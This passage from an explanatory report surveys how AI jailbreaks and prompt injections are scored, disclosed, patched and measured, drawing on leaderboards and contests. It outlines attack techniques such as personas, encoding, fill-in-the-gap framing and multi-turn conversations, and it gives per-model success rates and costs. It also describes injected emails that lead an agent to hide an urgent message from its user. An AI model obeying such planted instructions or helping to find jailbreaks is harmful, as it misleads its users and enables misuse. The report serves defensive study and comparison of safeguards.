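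| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how far the other three can move it. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until then. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it.

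Neither scheme would have settled the argument over Fable 5. If weaker models could do everything that Amazon's technique unlocked, the jailbreak added no capability and belongs at the bottom of either scale. The rating therefore depends on the comparison with weaker models, which Anthropic ran itself. A common scale can settle such a dispute only if an independent party runs that comparison.

Measuring severity against existing tools also makes a jailbreak's score depend on what other developers release. When one developer releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models score as less severe, because attackers have an alternative. This is sensible for deciding which repair to make first, but scores can fall over time while attackers become more capable.

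### Bug bounties and secrecy

Developers can't score or fix jailbreaks they don't know about. Many software companies pay outsiders to report flaws through bug bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that AI companies have set theirs up badly. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement requires participants to get the company's consent before discussing jailbreaks, even ones it has already fixed. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see.

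Some companies may have no channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Companies may also fear that a record of known dangers would help someone who later sued them.

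Google argues that disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work by many kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this reply for familiar kinds of attack, but a test on a fixed set of attacks can't establish that such repairs last.

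There is good reason for secrecy, since anyone who posts a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it also gives it to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose a time limit. Researchers would keep quiet while the developer works on a fix, then be free to describe the problem in general terms. They also want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, warn every affected company at once and publish how long fixes take. Their model is CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. A clearinghouse would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because a researcher who has signed one company's agreement may not be free to warn the others.

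Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper has had his own reports ignored, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They credit Anthropic with a newer programme, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, that meets several of their demands. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, warn other companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme doesn't pay, so it does little to stop people selling jailbreaks to criminals.

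### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can replace the classifier overnight for every user. If it publishes the model's weights instead, it can release a better version but can't alter or recall the copies that people have already downloaded. An attacker can keep the old version, run it without a classifier, and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

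Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights from the start. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the security company Gray Swan, says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that people who host an open-weight model themselves want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in". Ming and colleagues note that if this is the only protection, nothing stops an attacker who gets past the model's training.

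Patches can still protect open models against prompt injection, because the person who runs the model is the victim of the attack. If the bookshop's owner hosts an open model, she wants it to ignore instructions planted in her email, so she will install a new version or filter. Someone who runs his own copy to get help with a crime won't install a patch that makes the model refuse.

### When repairs keep pace with attacks

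Developers who can patch a system have to do so at least as fast as new attacks appear. Sangfor's system encountered 15 new threats in two months, or seven or eight a month. Staff who could handle three or four a month would have fallen steadily further behind. The automated system left one threat for staff to handle by hand.

A developer who clears every report may still leave her system open for much of the time. Suppose an attacker takes T days to find a working attack, uses it until the developer has noticed and fixed it F days later, and then starts looking for another. The share of the time during which he has a working attack is

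F / (F + T)

Fixing one prompt hardly changes T, because the attacker can reword it. A fix that covers a whole family of similar prompts makes the next successful prompt harder to find. If such a fix cuts the success rate of new variants 15-fold, as in the tests by Peng and colleagues, and the search takes 15 times as long, an attacker who needed one day now needs 15.

| Time to notice and fix | Fix covers one prompt (T = 1 day) | Fix covers a family (T = 15 days) |
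|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 6% |
| 14 days | 93% | 48% |

The developer can cut the share of time the attacker has a working attack to 6% only if her fixes are both broad and fast and she notices attacks quickly. If she takes 30 days to notice an attack and one day to fix it, the attacker has a working attack 67% of the time, even when every fix covers a whole family of attacks. A published repair time measured from the day of the report would leave out those 30 days.

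An attacker can improve their odds by finding new attacks while the old one still works and saving them for later. Fixing only the prompt in use disables none of these saved attacks, but fixing the whole family of attacks it belongs to may disable many of them.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques and found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 per working jailbreak. A developer who patched these one at a time would face a very long list, since 60 techniques can form 34,220 different sets of three. Blocking the 60 techniques would block all of those sets. This seems feasible, because the same search found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

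Broad fixes can cause more false alarms. If each fix blocks another 0.1% of harmless requests, 50 fixes block about 5%. A developer who wants to keep patching therefore has to make earlier fixes more precise, as Anthropic did when it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier.

Whether patching is enough also depends on how quickly an attack does harm. Peng and colleagues expect it to work best where each failure does little damage, or where the attacker needs a jailbroken model for weeks. Developers also get some warning if people try a new jailbreak on trivial requests, such as getting the model to swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. But if a single answer can cause serious harm, the attacker may have it before the developer receives the first report.

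## How well current models withstand attack

How soon an attacker gets that answer depends heavily on which model he attacks. Testers measure the difference by the money he must spend, the hours of expert work he needs, and his chance of success within a set number of attempts. If every attempt on a model had the same chance p of success, cost c dollars and took t hours, he would need on average 1/p attempts, c/p dollars and t/p hours, and the three measures would agree. In practice they can disagree, because each comes from tests with a different kind of attacker. A program that recombines old tricks may fail against a model that an expert breaks in an afternoon.

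### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. To build the attacks, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by presenting it as a gap to fill in an invented reference book. The other 44 strengthen or disguise an attack, for instance by giving the model a persona or encoding the request. The 67 techniques allow over 100 million combinations.

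The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work. They tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To keep costs down, they began with eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

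| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers had tested two weeks earlier, also withstood every attack.

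The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The prices in the table come from random search, so an experienced attacker with the same toolkit would presumably pay much less. But the guided attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that a developer can use cheap random testing to find the domains where a model is weak.

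Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, even though no tested attack succeeded against them. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 attempts without a success are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%, which would be about 300,000 of the toolkit's possible combinations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) therefore gives $14,000 as a minimum cost for an attacker who searches this way, and warns that the result doesn't certify either model as secure.

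The test also counted a reply as a success only if it passed three automatic graders, which checked that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details. People labelled 600 replies by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the graders miss that share of every attack's successes, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Timm and colleagues don't think this affects the ranking, but some attacks that worked on most requests may have counted as failures. An attack that works on half the requests would also count as a failure, though it might be enough for someone who needs only one answer.

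The prices are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and the graders didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

A more serious limitation is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, although they note that these can work well on the most robust models, where static attacks tend to make little progress. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

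### Hours of expert work

Models face a harder test from experts who look for new attacks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes the work of Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks leading companies' models and helps the companies fix what it finds. The team had got past the safeguards of every model it had tried. This took about ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later.

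The increase from ten minutes to seven hours somewhat exaggerates the progress, because in the ten-minute case the team used a public attack it already knew and hardly had to search. But Davies says his team's methods have improved along with the defences. If so, the team can now do more in seven hours than it could before, and the figures understate the improvement in defences. He calls the measure "pretty rough".

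The time an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants. On the same model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological weapons and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Times also varied widely between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

Public claims of jailbreaks are hard to interpret because some subjects are more heavily defended than others. Someone who posts that they broke a new model on its first day may have succeeded on insults or another lightly defended subject, while its developer truthfully reports strong resistance on biology. Others can verify the post only if they can see the requests and replies and repeat the attack.

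The institute also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the testing took several rounds and that the company repaired its safeguards in response to the institute's findings. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding a software flaw and developing a way to exploit it. They also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. The institute expects further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

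FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the same model, but the two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Successive versions up to the launch, with repairs along the way | The public version, in the week of 13 July 2026 |
| Attacks | New ones that experts developed with live feedback | 1,500 fixed combinations, mostly of public techniques |
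| Inside information | The exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts | None |
| Requests | Cyberattacks, including long tasks for an agent | Chat requests in five domains |
| Universal jailbreaks found | Some in every round | None |

The results are compatible because the tests differed in both the attackers and the system attacked. Fixed combinations of public techniques failed against the released system, while experts with inside information kept finding new attacks on the versions that led up to it. Neither test shows how long a skilled outsider would need to break the released system. An outsider would probably need longer than the institute did, because outsiders can't see the classifiers' verdicts. But OpenAI had repaired only the jailbreaks it knew about, and the institute evidently thought there were more.

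OpenAI's own search, which used 700,000 GPU hours, also found universal jailbreaks. The company tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

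That zero applies to one jailbreak, which OpenAI already had when it made the repairs. The company thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

OpenAI's monitoring is weaker for cyberattacks than for biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. The examples were not adaptive attacks, so the figures don't predict how often an expert would get through, but they suggest that the cyber safeguards had more gaps for the institute to find.

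### Success within a number of attempts

Counting attempts makes most sense for prompt injection, because someone who plants instructions in emails or on web pages can often try many times with little effort. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection; attackers compromised it within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

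If the 15 attacks were independent attempts on the same target, these rates would correspond to about 0.16% per attempt for Argon, 7% for Kimi and 17% for Nemotron. Nemotron's rate is about 40 times Argon's over 15 attacks, but would be over 100 times Argon's per attempt, because a weak model's rate gets closer to the maximum of 100% with repeated attempts.

Neither news report explains whether the 15 attacks are fixed texts or successive attempts by an attacker who learns from each failure. The difference matters because attackers with no memory of their earlier attempts never won in the test by Jain and colleagues.

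An earlier Gray Swan contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), measured success per attempt. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios where an agent handled tools, wrote code or used a computer. In most scenarios, an injection had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email about a contract as read and then omit it from a summary for the user.

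The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be about 7% and 74%, respectively. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so the contestants didn't seem to be running out of ideas.

The contest gave attackers some advantages they would rarely have in real life. They could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But each injection had only one turn to work, and most of the models ran with their reasoning turned off. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed, but they are more useful for comparing the models.

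CAISI, which worked with Gray Swan to analyse a red-teaming contest, found that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A developer who wants a demanding static attack set should therefore collect attacks that have beaten the strongest models.

Tests that use known attacks eventually become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI scores its models from 0 to 1 on how well they resist two sets of known prompt injections. The first set reaches the model through connectors, which link it to outside services such as email. The second set contains stronger attacks and reaches the model through search results and the output of software tools.

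| Model | Connectors | Search and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000 on connectors, so that test can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust. A fair score on known attacks is also weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts. GPT-5.1 resisted about two-thirds of the connector attacks, but GPT-Red, which could test its draft attacks, beat it in most scenarios from a different set.

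In August 2026, OpenAI added attacks by GPT-Red to its tests of the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI measures the share of individual attempts that succeed, which is usually lower than the share of targets breached within 15 attempts. Comparing this figure directly with Gray Swan's would make OpenAI's models look more robust than they are.

Even the number of messages in an attempt can change which model looks safer. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, using both single messages and longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these attack success rates:

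| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6 against single messages, and clearly less safe in conversations. Attackers did worse against Nova Micro in conversations than with single messages, which is odd because an attacker with several messages can always stop after one. The conversations must have used different attacks or different requests, so comparing the two columns can't isolate the effect of the extra messages. Cisco also sells security products, and its report recommends protection outside the model.

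### Why some models resist better than others

Models' general capability has been only weakly related to their robustness, even though more capable models might be expected to understand better what an attacker is trying to do. Davies compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their robustness in a contest that his institute ran with Gray Swan. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Dziemian and colleagues also found a weak relationship, and the most vulnerable model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the more capable.

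A low R² could partly reflect a poor measure of capability, and Davies accepts that GPQA is a flawed one. Better evidence comes from the model that took his team five hours to break on biological weapons and ten minutes on other subjects. Its general capability was the same throughout, so the difference almost certainly comes from the work its developer put into defending one subject.

Test results for GPT-5.6 Sol also support his view. The model is more capable than GPT-5.5, but when OpenAI tested the two without their outer safeguards, they resisted jailbreaks about equally well. On severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave slightly fewer safe answers, scoring 0.943 compared with 0.958 for GPT-5.5. Any improvement in the product's resistance to jailbreaks therefore probably came from the classifiers and monitors around the model.

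Grok's defences improved unevenly between versions 4.3 and 4.5. In FAR.AI's test, ten of the guided attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. This looks like a targeted repair for biology, but FAR.AI could test only the resulting model, so it could not confirm the cause.

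Capability still has some effect on robustness. When Cisco's researchers turned on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks in conversation fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. The companies with the best safeguards in FAR.AI's test, Anthropic and OpenAI, also make some of the most capable models, so it is hard to separate the effects of safeguards and capability by comparing companies. Timm and colleagues attribute these companies' lead to more than a year of work on layered defences. The defences they recommend to the other companies are all publicly known.

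A developer's ranking can change quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 13 models in Gray Swan's contest, and Gemini 4 Argon was the least vulnerable in Gray Swan's later tracker. The two tests differ too much to measure how much Google improved. Success against one kind of attack also doesn't carry over to another, so Argon's result on prompt injection is little evidence of whether Google has fixed the jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

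Davies's institute found openly released models, whose safeguards an attacker can remove, about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

### Who chooses the model

Someone who wants help with a crime can choose which model to ask. If breaking model i costs Cᵢ, he pays

min Cᵢ, taken over the models capable enough for the task

In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks at $24. An attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit could therefore expect to pay no more than that for help with most cyberattack requests that the model could handle. Raising the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 from $14,000 to $1 million would matter only for tasks that Grok 4.5 and the other weakly defended models couldn't manage, or in domains where their safeguards held.

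FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard for all leading models, under which no known or easily discovered version of the techniques in its collection should reliably produce dangerous help. A model that fails is weak against attacks that its competitors already stop, though new attacks may still succeed against one that passes. Regulators who want to require more than this have little guidance. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

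With prompt injection, the victim or the victim's employer has chosen the model. The bookshop's owner can't stop criminals from jailbreaking a model she doesn't use. But if Gray Swan's figures hold for the kind of email her agent reads, switching it from Nemotron to Argon would greatly reduce the chance that planted instructions take it over, regardless of which models others use.
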